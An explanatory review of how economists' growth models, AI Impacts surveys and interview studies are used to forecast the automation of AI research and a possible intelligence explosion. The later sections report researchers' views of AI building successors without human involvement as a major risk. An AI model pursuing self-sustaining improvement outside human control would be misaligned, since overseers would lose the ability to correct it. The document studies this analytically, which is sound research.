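# Using AI researchers' judgments to forecast the automation of AI research

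## What is being forecast, and why researchers are asked

AI research and development, or AI research for short, is the work of making AI systems more capable or cheaper. It includes engineering, running experiments, preparing data and choosing what to try next. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. The AI company Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite that figure in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as part of their evidence that AI companies are automating their own research. They also ask whether this automation could compress years of progress into months.

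The idea of automating AI research dates to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a statistician, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Anyone forecasting the automation of AI research can draw on two bodies of knowledge. Economists have models of how research effort turns into progress, which show what quantities matter. AI researchers do this research every day and may know roughly how large some of those quantities are.

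### Three questions that get confused

The automation of AI research raises three questions: when AI will be able to do research tasks, how much it speeds up research now, and whether that speed-up leads to further speed-ups. Public discussion tends to merge them, although answering one settles little about the others.

Automation means AI doing a research task with little or no human work, and it comes in degrees. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from a researcher who uses AI to suggest hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers who carry out every stage. Many well-known predictions concern automation alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that some AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028.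 Neither prediction includes a rate of progress. What AI could do also differs from what companies have it do. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call research "automatable" once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, but note that people might keep doing the work because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

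Acceleration, unlike automation, means that AI capabilities improve faster than they did over some stated earlier period, whatever the cause. A company may accelerate without automating anything, for example by buying three times as many chips. Another may automate most of its programming and find that its researchers now spend their days waiting for experiments to finish, so the 80% figure for code does not measure speed. One person's gain also does not translate directly into the company's. The individual gain is usually called uplift, the factor by which access to AI raises a worker's output, and it depends on whether one measures the time saved on fixed tasks or the value of everything the person now gets done.

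Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger claim than either. It means that AI progress would keep getting faster even if human labor, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. If a programming assistant doubled every researcher's output overnight and then never improved again, AI would have sped up research, but it would not make each following year faster than the last. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to speed up further improvements by enough to outweigh whatever is slowing research down.

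The phrase "intelligence explosion" adds to the confusion because its meaning varies. Cunningham and colleagues use it in the mathematical sense, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan, Winter and colleagues use it for a dramatic acceleration driven by AI, with years of advances arriving in months or less. A respondent could consistently give the first a probability near zero and the second a probability of one third.

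### A formula for research

The simplest model that can tell these cases apart comes from the economics of growth. Economists had built models in which a country with more researchers grows faster. Charles Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized economies contradicts this prediction, and proposed a modified version. The number of researchers had gone up a great deal and growth had not. Applied to AI, the central equation of the revised model is:

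new ideas per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labor, and A is the stock of ideas accumulated so far. In work on AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. By one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. On that measure, A rose 700-fold.

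The two Greek letters are easiest to understand through elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. If a laboratory hires 10% more researchers and gets about 5% more new ideas, the elasticity of ideas to labor is about 0.5. In a formula built from powers, like this one, the exponents are the elasticities, so λ (lambda) is the elasticity of new ideas to research labor. It is below one when researchers duplicate each other's work or cannot usefully divide a problem among themselves. If λ is 0.5, going from 100 researchers to 200 yields only 41% more ideas per year.

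The exponent on A, which is 1−β (beta), describes what past discoveries do to new ones. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, and there the meaning of β is plainer:

growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is above zero, a larger stock of ideas lowers the growth rate. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find, meaning that the same staff, working just as hard, achieves a smaller percentage improvement each year. Charles Jones (2021) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that when β is between zero and one, past discoveries still make researchers more productive in absolute terms, but not by enough to maintain the percentage growth rate. When β is above one, even absolute gains become harder to achieve. Jones estimates that β is roughly 3 for the productivity of the whole US economy, assuming that λ is one.

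Computer chips are the standard example. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling chip density had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density grew about 35% a year throughout, so an outsider would not have noticed that progress was getting harder. Jones estimates from this history that β is only about 0.2. Even with a value this small, after a millionfold gain in density it takes about sixteen times the original research effort to hold the growth rate steady. Had the workforce stayed at its original size, growth would have slowed to about a sixteenth of its starting rate.

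### The loop that AI adds

In the 1995 model, the additional researchers are people, so population growth limits their number in the long run. AI changes this because better algorithms can provide more or better research labor. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add AI capabilities to the model as a separate variable, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and the computing power used for training. This creates a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better algorithms.

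The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities of its steps. Suppose, for illustration, that making algorithms 1% more efficient makes AI 0.5% more capable, and that making AI 1% more capable yields 0.6% more new ideas. The loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. One weak step can keep the loop weak even if the other is strong. Acceleration sustains itself when the loop's strength plus the direct effect of old ideas on new ones (1−β) is more than one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes a separate term for the delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity, which covers the time needed to train, evaluate and deploy a successor.

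In one extreme case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and every doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets those chips run twice as many equally good artificial researchers. L then grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Much of the debate is therefore about the ratio r = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values of r for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

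Much depends on this ratio, and it is hard to measure. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) surveyed the ways of estimating it in *Estimating Idea Production* and were fairly pessimistic. It is often unclear whose effort to count. For a chess program, the relevant input might be the few people who write the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the first group can grow much faster than the second. If computing power for experiments was also growing, an analyst who counts only people will credit them with gains that the added computing power made possible. In many practical cases, Erdil and colleagues report, no available measure of research input explains the record of progress significantly better than assuming that input has no effect at all. Hardly anyone believes that assumption, but there is too little data to refute it.

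### What the formula leaves blank

Even a perfect estimate of r would describe only the world after full automation. For the years before that, when people and AI systems share the work, the formula also depends on quantities for which there is little historical data. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) reduces these to the share of research tasks that AI can perform, how productive it is at those tasks, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall research progress.

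Cunningham and colleagues consider AI's usefulness to researchers the hardest input to estimate. Uplift studies compare work done with AI to work done without it, but the model requires an estimate of how much more research gets done when the AI improves slightly. Counting artificial researchers doesn't solve the problem, because quality and quantity may not be interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) rejects as implausible the standard model's implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates the range of tasks AI can do from the amount of work it does with a given amount of computing power.

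The pace of research also depends on the tasks that AI cannot do. Charles Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If people keep making such decisions, they limit how fast the rest of the work can go. Chan, Winter and colleagues concede that nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow research.

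The last unknown is how far additional labor could make up for a shortage of the computing power researchers need to run experiments, say by designing smaller experiments or choosing them better. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power. An attempt to estimate it from changes in relative prices was inconclusive. A proper experiment would randomly assign research teams different amounts of staff and computing power, which is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the much cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

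The values a forecaster fills in can decide a model's result. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple simulation in which full automation of software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, leads to infinite growth within six years. Cunningham and colleagues, in a paper that shares one author and uses a closely related model, conclude that the feedback is probably too weak at present to sustain an acceleration. The two results are compatible because the simulation starts from a level of automation that has not yet been reached. The equations cannot show how close we are to that level, so someone has to judge it.

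### What researchers can and cannot know

Researchers are asked partly because other sources are so poor. Leading companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The tests used to compare AI models concentrate on software engineering, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues note, and measure little of the skill of choosing which idea to pursue. People who train models know whether last month's project stalled for lack of chips, working code or good ideas. Some of what they know is unwritten, such as the rules of thumb and improvised interventions that keep a large training run on course. Open-ended interviews with laboratory staff about where AI falls short are among the data that Cunningham and colleagues would most like to see. Spending figures also reflect this kind of judgment, because economists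 who infer an input's value from what a company spends on it are relying on the beliefs of the managers who set the budget.

Doing research, judging one's own productivity and predicting a field's progress are different skills, and practice at one gives little training in the others. To say how much AI helped last month, researchers have to estimate what they would have done without it. In an Anthropic survey, staff put their productivity uplift from AI at about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even an accurate estimate would overstate the gain to research as a whole, because human labor is only one input to research.

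Prediction is harder still, because researchers know the bottlenecks in the current mix of people, chips and software, and the scenarios in question lie far outside it. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Such companies now employ thousands. No one has worked in a laboratory like that, so a researcher's sense of what 10% more help would do may be a poor guide to what a thousandfold increase would do. Forecasters also get very little feedback to learn from when their forecasts reach years ahead.

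Researchers also disagree with one another. In July 2025, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop on automated AI research, where experts disagreed about whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. Their views were tied so closely to different assumptions about how AI research works that the organizers doubted new data would settle the matter. Many of the people best placed to observe this research work for companies that profit from the expectation of rapid progress, and outsiders depend almost entirely on what those companies choose to release.

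People have tried to get at this knowledge in very different ways. Some have surveyed thousands of AI authors, interviewed a few researchers at length, or convened panels of experts and experienced forecasters. Others have broken research into lists of tasks, timed developers with and without AI, or asked researchers to estimate how much AI increases their own productivity. The answers can be compared with company records of computing power, and a few models use them as inputs. Some old predictions can also be checked now that their dates have passed.

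## Surveys of thousands of AI authors, and how the wording changed the answers

The best-known attempt to collect AI researchers' predictions is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research organization. Katja Grace has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results were still unpublished in October 2025, when Grace wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025) gives the fullest account of the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

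For the 2023 round, the team collected about 21,800 names from papers published the year before at five leading AI conferences and in one journal. They found email addresses for 92% of these authors, and about 18,500 of the addresses worked. In October 2023, 2,778 people (15%) responded. Each person saw only some of the questions, so a typical result rests on far fewer answers, about 250 for each task. All respondents had recently published AI research, but they had not necessarily worked at a company that trains the largest models. The median respondent had spent five years in their area.

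### Who answered

A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey with such a long mailing list, but if the 85% who did not take part think differently from those who did, the results misdescribe the field. People with strong opinions about the future of AI might well be more likely to accept an invitation to discuss it, so Grace and colleagues kept the invitations vague about the subject. They also tested the effect of payment by offering 5% of the list $50 or an equal gift to charity, and another 5% nothing. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including those initially offered nothing.

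The survey team checked for bias in who responded and found no sign of a large one. Most groups had responded at similar rates, and only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, which makes it unlikely that enthusiasts and alarmists dominated the sample. These checks can reveal that a group is missing, but they can't establish that the members of a group who responded think like those who didn't.

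### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

A belief about when something will happen is a probability distribution over many years, which a survey can ask about in more than one way. A random half of the respondents estimated how likely a milestone was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Someone with settled beliefs would describe the same distribution either way.

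The two halves of the sample gave very different forecasts. AI Impacts defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents who received fixed probabilities gave this an even chance within 17 years, while those who received fixed years gave it an even chance within 34. Fixed years had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Nobody has established the cause, but respondents may treat the years in the question as a hint about what range is reasonable. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in a preprint of the same paper, say they do not know which wording is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, which produced a combined date of 2047.

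The headline year also depends on how they combined the answers. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average probability reaches 50%. A skeptical minority can move that year a long way. Suppose 55% of respondents are sure that a milestone will arrive by 2040 and the other 45% are sure that it never will. The average then passes 50% by 2040. If 10% of all respondents switch from the first opinion to the second, the average never reaches 50%.

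### Every task or every job

The survey also asked about human-level performance in terms of jobs. An occupation counts as fully automatable when machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and "full automation of labor" means that all occupations are fully automatable. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

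In every round, the forecast date for machines being able to do all jobs was more than sixty years later than the date for all tasks. It should be no later, because jobs consist of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the same is presumably true of every job. The 2016 and 2022 rounds can be compared with the 2023 round because, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains, almost all the questions stayed the same.

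| Round | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know the cause. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That difference could explain a gap of decades if respondents thought such a disruption fairly likely. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work only when they read "occupations", and some may have ignored the instruction about adoption.

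The order of the questions is another possible explanation. Before estimating when all jobs would be automated, respondents gave dates for four particular occupations and then named one they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking of a hard case first may have led them to give a later date for all jobs. Grace and colleagues report that the most common answers fell under "Computer and Mathematical" occupations, the respondents' own line of work. Respondents may be right about how hard that work is to automate, but they also know its difficulties far better than those of, say, nursing.

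### The job of AI researcher

Respondents estimated dates for the automation of four occupations, including AI researcher. Grace and colleagues chart AI researcher and surgeon among the distant milestones, and truck driver and retail salesperson among those that respondents expected by roughly the mid-2030s. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for AI researcher moved earlier by more than the date for all tasks, which shifted 13 years, but by less than the date for all jobs, which shifted 48 years. AI researcher was also the only one of the four occupations with an earlier date in 2023 than in 2016.

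This answer came from the same block of questions as the answers about jobs, so whatever made those so late probably affected it too. Other respondents judged parts of the job as separate tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to. Respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further) on its own. They gave an even chance that AI could replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper within 12 years, and that it could research and write one within 19 years.

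The preprint also describes a question about something close to the quantities in the growth models. Respondents estimated how much less AI would have progressed over the previous decade if one of five inputs had been halved. They thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it least, although they considered all five inputs important.

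In principle, such answers could help estimate λ, the elasticity of new ideas to research labor. If half the effort would have produced 30% fewer ideas in a year, λ would be about 0.5. But the question covered a decade, during which a smaller research community would also have had fewer past discoveries to build on, so the answers combine λ with that effect. Grace and colleagues noticed an excess of 0% and 100% answers and suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question. The other answers also varied widely.

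### An even chance of what?

Respondents rated how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and in less than five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. The median answer in 2022 and 2023 was "even chance", a category that ran from 41% to 60%.

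This is not a 50% forecast of an intelligence explosion, because the argument is only that the loop *could* cause one in a world where AI already does almost all the research. More direct questions drew lower probabilities for the short run. The median respondent saw a 20% chance that global technological progress would have sped up dramatically two years after high-level machine intelligence, and a 10% chance that AI would by then be vastly better than people at all professions. For thirty years after, the figures were 80% and 60%. Grace and colleagues conclude that the typical respondent did not expect an explosion but considered it a substantial possibility. Although respondents had changed their minds since 2016 about when human-level AI would come, the median answers about what would follow had hardly moved.

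Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, objects to survey questions that tell people to assume high-level machine intelligence will exist. Not every researcher accepts that it will, and Dietterich argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. A conditional question is legitimate if readers remember that the answers depend on the condition. But it is less suited to forecasting AI research because it skips the years of partial automation, the period for which the growth models most lack data.

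### From 2022 to 2023, and since

The forecast date for machines doing every task moved by one year in the six years between the first two rounds, then by 13 years in the about fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but the wider sample does not explain the change, because respondents from the original two venues held much the same opinions as the rest. Forecasts for particular tasks moved far less. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 were forecast for earlier dates than before and 11 for later ones, and the average shift was one year. The date for machines doing every task seems to have depended more on respondents' general impression of the field than on their views of what AI would do next.

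These forecasts are now out of date. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes leading AI systems that can program, do mathematics and research, use tools and work coherently over long periods. Such systems can easily build a payment-processing website or fine-tune a language model, both of which respondents had thought at least 50% likely by 2028. In 2023 respondents also gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal within 22 years, and of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, so both milestones arrived about three years after the survey.

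A milestone that arrives early does not by itself refute a forecast, because respondents spread their probability over many decades, including the first few years. The two mathematical milestones are also closely related, so they count as little more than one miss. But that miss was about two decades, and it concerns a skill that AI research uses. Whether AI can research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper is harder to score, since someone has to decide what counts as high quality.

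### What researchers want, and what worries them

In early November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress.

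Opinion may well have shifted, but the difference between the two percentages does not measure by how much, because the questions were worded differently. The 2023 question asked which rate of *global* progress over five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and the slowest option was "much slower", with no option to stop. A researcher could want the largest companies to slow down and still hope for faster progress elsewhere. A wish to slow down also does not show when someone expects AI to improve itself. Someone may want a halt because self-improvement looks imminent, or because even a remote chance of losing control seems too high.

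The results also differ when researchers answer in their own words. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers did not fit the field's reputation for being fixated on existential threats. The two findings are compatible, because people asked about extinction will give a probability even if they would never have raised the subject, and someone may think extinction 10% likely while worrying more about something that is already happening.

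### Whether averaging rescues the forecasts

In *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn't a great guide* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Grace recommends treating the individual guesses of the 2016 respondents as only weak evidence. The case for the surveys rests on their averages. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are poor.

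Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person, because guesses that are too early offset guesses that are too late. Suppose individual answers scatter around a common center with a standard deviation of 30 years. The random error in an average of 1,714 answers, the number behind the 2047 date, is then 30 divided by the square root of 1,714, or about nine months. Averaging does not reduce an error that everyone shares, so a larger survey would not remove the 17-year gap between the two ways of asking for a date. The narrower confidence band around the 2023 forecast reflects the larger sample and does not mean that respondents had come to agree.

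Grace and colleagues accept that framing effects are a reason to doubt aggregate forecasts as well as individual ones. They cite an extreme case from a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates estimated the risk of a catastrophe from AI. Those who first saw examples of the odds of rare events gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those who did not. Training in AI and mathematics may protect researchers from a shift that large, but it did not prevent smaller shifts in the survey they answered. Combining two wordings, as AI Impacts does, removes the bias only if the truth lies midway between the answers they produce.

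The aggregate is more useful for comparisons over time. If a wording makes everyone answer ten years too late in both 2022 and 2023, subtracting one date from the other removes the bias. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates for high-level machine intelligence, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years, so respondents had come to expect it sooner, although the new date may still be inaccurate.

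Evidence from other groups is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes work in which both AI experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate forecasts) underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by contrast, the median forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, though too low on revenue growth. Those forecasters were looking only a year ahead, at quantities that could be checked when the year ended.

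## Interviews about what would hold automated research back

The AI Impacts surveys recorded when researchers expected AI to do their work, but not what they thought was holding it back. Two respondents can give the same date for different reasons, or dates decades apart even though they expect the same abilities from AI. Interviewers asked researchers for their reasons in three studies published between 2024 and 2026, which covered at most 38 researchers in total.

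### Who took part, and what the interviewers asked

Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each in *Automation of AI R&D*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. Owen found them through recent publications, professional contacts and referrals. Four had worked on large language models at leading companies or in prominent open-source projects. The participants described a typical working day and predicted which of their tasks AI would take over within five years. They also commented on two test problems for AI systems: changing part of a language model's design and measuring the effect, and fixing a bug in code that runs on graphics chips. Owen then went through the answers several times and labeled recurring themes, a method called thematic analysis.

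All eight interviewees expected AI to take over coding and debugging before it could form hypotheses or interpret results. Engineering filled most of their time and planning took much less, though six stressed its importance. They disagreed about how quickly automation would come. Two thought that within five years AI would carry out experiments from a plain-language description, two expected only modest help, and the other four expected better assistants but little full automation.

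For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. They asked participants to imagine that AI had already automated their company, rather than to predict when it would. In the scenario, 30 AI copies replace each employee, and each copy has the original's skills and thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much mental labor. Computing power for experiments keeps growing at its recent rate, and the copies run on additional chips. The participants estimated how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone, and how long several years' worth of ordinary progress would take. They then considered possible ways around a shortage of computing power, such as writing code without bugs. The interviewers grouped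 the answers by topic and published each person's estimates separately. All five participants came from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

The largest and most recent of the three studies is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted, in August and September 2025. They found seven through the literature on the subject, eight through conference workshops and ten through contacts and recommendations, and they asked early participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The 14 questions covered how AI might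 accelerate research, what companies would do with such systems, and what risks would follow. Severin Field alone drew up the categories for sorting the answers. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then used the transcripts to classify the participants' positions on the main disputes. Nobody measured how often a second person would have sorted the answers the same way.

Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. They differed over what might block it.

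The number of participants who named an obstacle may not match the number who consider it important. Three of Owen's eight participants, 11 of Field's 25 and most of Forethought's five named computing power, but no interviewer asked every participant about a full list of obstacles, and those who didn't mention computing power may have taken it for granted. Forethought's scenario also removed any shortage of labor, which made other shortages more likely to come up. Sampling error is large too. Even if Owen had picked the eight participants at random, two of them naming an obstacle would be consistent with about 3% to 65% of the field naming it.

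### Where AI's own work falls short

Four of Owen's participants named reliability as an obstacle. If an AI agent implements and tests a method from a paper and reports that it does not work, the researcher cannot tell whether the idea is bad or the agent made a mistake. Checking can take long enough to cancel the benefit of delegating the work. Two of the four expected AI to become substantially more reliable within five years.

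Four participants also named open-ended planning as an obstacle. An engineer may be told only to raise a model's score on a test from 75% to 80%, and has to work out what to change, in what order, and when to give up. Three mentioned the related problem of long context. One of them pointed out that a model may accept an entire codebase as input and still be unable to use it. Two participants expected planning to improve substantially within five years, and one expected the same of long context.

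Two people named deep reasoning and two named novelty, and none of them predicted such an improvement. Models do worst on tasks unlike those in their training data, and work at the frontier of AI consists largely of such tasks. Some training methods work only at very large scale, so few people have used them. Other knowledge, such as how to deal with faults in a large computing cluster, never appears in published papers.

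By 2025 the discussion had shifted toward research taste, the skill of judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Fifteen of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas. A PhD student said this might be hard to learn because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but models tend to learn what is typical. The student added that even people with decades of experience struggle to spot the exceptions.

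Two of the five researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about the value of better research taste. One argued that competent researchers already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. The other thought that a small number of experiments produce most of the value, in which case better choices could add a great deal. The size of this benefit matters to a forecaster as much as when AI will acquire taste, because if the first researcher is right, even superhuman judgment would speed up research only slightly.

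### What faster thinking would not fix

Interviewees who mentioned a shortage of computing power meant different things. Most of Forethought's five meant experimental compute, the computing power that research experiments use. One said experiments were already waiting in a queue, so having more people to think up experiments would not speed up research enormously. Three of Owen's participants worried about the cost of running the AI workers, and thought companies might prefer to use spare chips for experiments and larger models. That problem did not arise in Forethought's scenario, which gave the copies their own chips. Of the 11 people in Field's study, some saw computing power as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others saw physical limits that might rule out explosive growth.

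Even with plenty of chips, a training run takes time. Suppose a ten-week project consists of six weeks of thinking and coding and four weeks of waiting for results, and each result determines what to try next. Researchers who think 30 times as fast finish their part in about a day and a half, but they still wait four weeks, so the project goes only about 2.4 times as fast. More copies of these researchers do not shorten the wait, because experiments can run side by side only when none depends on another's result.

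Smaller experiments could reduce the wait and the cost. Researchers already test most ideas on small models first, and writing the code usually limits how many they can test. But small tests can mislead. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 or GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2 at all. A laboratory that tested this only on small models could have discarded one of the most useful techniques in the field.

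Five of Field's interviewees named data as a bottleneck, and one researcher at a leading company thought it might be the only real one, because it limits how far a system can improve itself. A participant in Forethought's study pointed to robotics, where data comes from machines moving in the physical world, so adding researchers doesn't speed up its collection. Another participant thought AI workers could ease the shortage by writing better training data than people have produced.

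Coordination came up as both an obstacle and an opportunity. Adding engineers to a project can slow it down, since they have to divide up the work and review one another's code, and this might badly slow a company with 30 times as many workers. Yet one of Forethought's five interviewees expected large gains from better organization. In human companies, teams pursue projects of doubtful value and executives cannot absorb everything they need to know. AI copies might largely avoid these problems.

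Two of Owen's participants said that even if AI writes the code perfectly, the researcher may still have to study it closely before forming the next hypothesis. Researchers who write their own code see every decision that went into it, and they use that knowledge when a result looks strange.

### Five answers to the same scenario

Forethought summarizes the five researchers as estimating that AI progress would be perhaps 2 to 20 times as fast as before, though their individual answers vary more than that. In the table, the gain from smaller experiments applies to the experimental part of a project, and the gain from better allocation applies to the whole project.

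| Researcher | How long ordinary progress would take in the scenario | Gain from smaller experiments | Gain from better allocation of people and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' worth in 2 years; 10 in 4–5; 30 in 10 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 1.5 years | More than from removing all bugs (1.5–2 times) | About the same as from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 10 times | 10–100 times |
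| 4 | 3 years' worth in 0.3 years; 10 in 3–4 | "Massively speeds things up" | Little |
| 5 | 3 years' worth in 1 year; 10 in 1–2 | 15–20% | 5% |

Researcher 1's first answer is a speed-up of only 1.5 times. Researchers 4 and 5 disagree about how the speed-up changes over time as well as its size. Researcher 4 estimates that the first three years' worth of progress would take less than four months and the next seven years' worth about three years, so progress would slow after the initial burst. Researcher 5 estimates that the first three years' worth would take a year and the next seven at most another year, so progress would keep getting faster. Asking only for a single multiplier would have missed this difference.

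The estimates imply a range for λ, the elasticity of new ideas to research labor. If 900 times the labor makes research 2 to 20 times as fast, λ is between about 0.1 and 0.4, ignoring the effect of discoveries that accumulate along the way. Some of this wide range comes from disagreement about how much smaller experiments and better allocation would help. Researcher 3, the most optimistic, expected very large gains from them, while researcher 1 expected almost none. AI companies could study at least the gains from smaller experiments now, by checking how often their small experiments correctly predicted the results of large ones.

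Participants in Owen's interviews also disagreed about how much particular AI abilities would speed up research. Five of the eight predicted that AI able to do tasks like the first test problem would significantly accelerate AI research, and six predicted this for debugging. One estimated that AI with the first ability would automate 60% of their time, while another thought it would save hours or days in a project lasting months. The two participants who were pessimistic about the next five years also doubted that solving these problems would speed up research much. Owen concludes that they may have expected much the same progress in AI's abilities as their colleagues but considered those abilities less useful.

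### Companies, universities and the intelligence explosion

In interviews for *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. Of the 21 interviewees who addressed the question clearly, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI matched human AI researchers. Opinions did not always follow affiliation. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and a company researcher expected gradual change rather than a sudden breakthrough.

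The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process sustains itself and no longer needs people. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could improve itself in this way. Sixteen at some point expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, and 20 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least 11 did both. Someone can doubt that an explosion will happen and still consider it one of the main risks, so neither number measures how many expect one.

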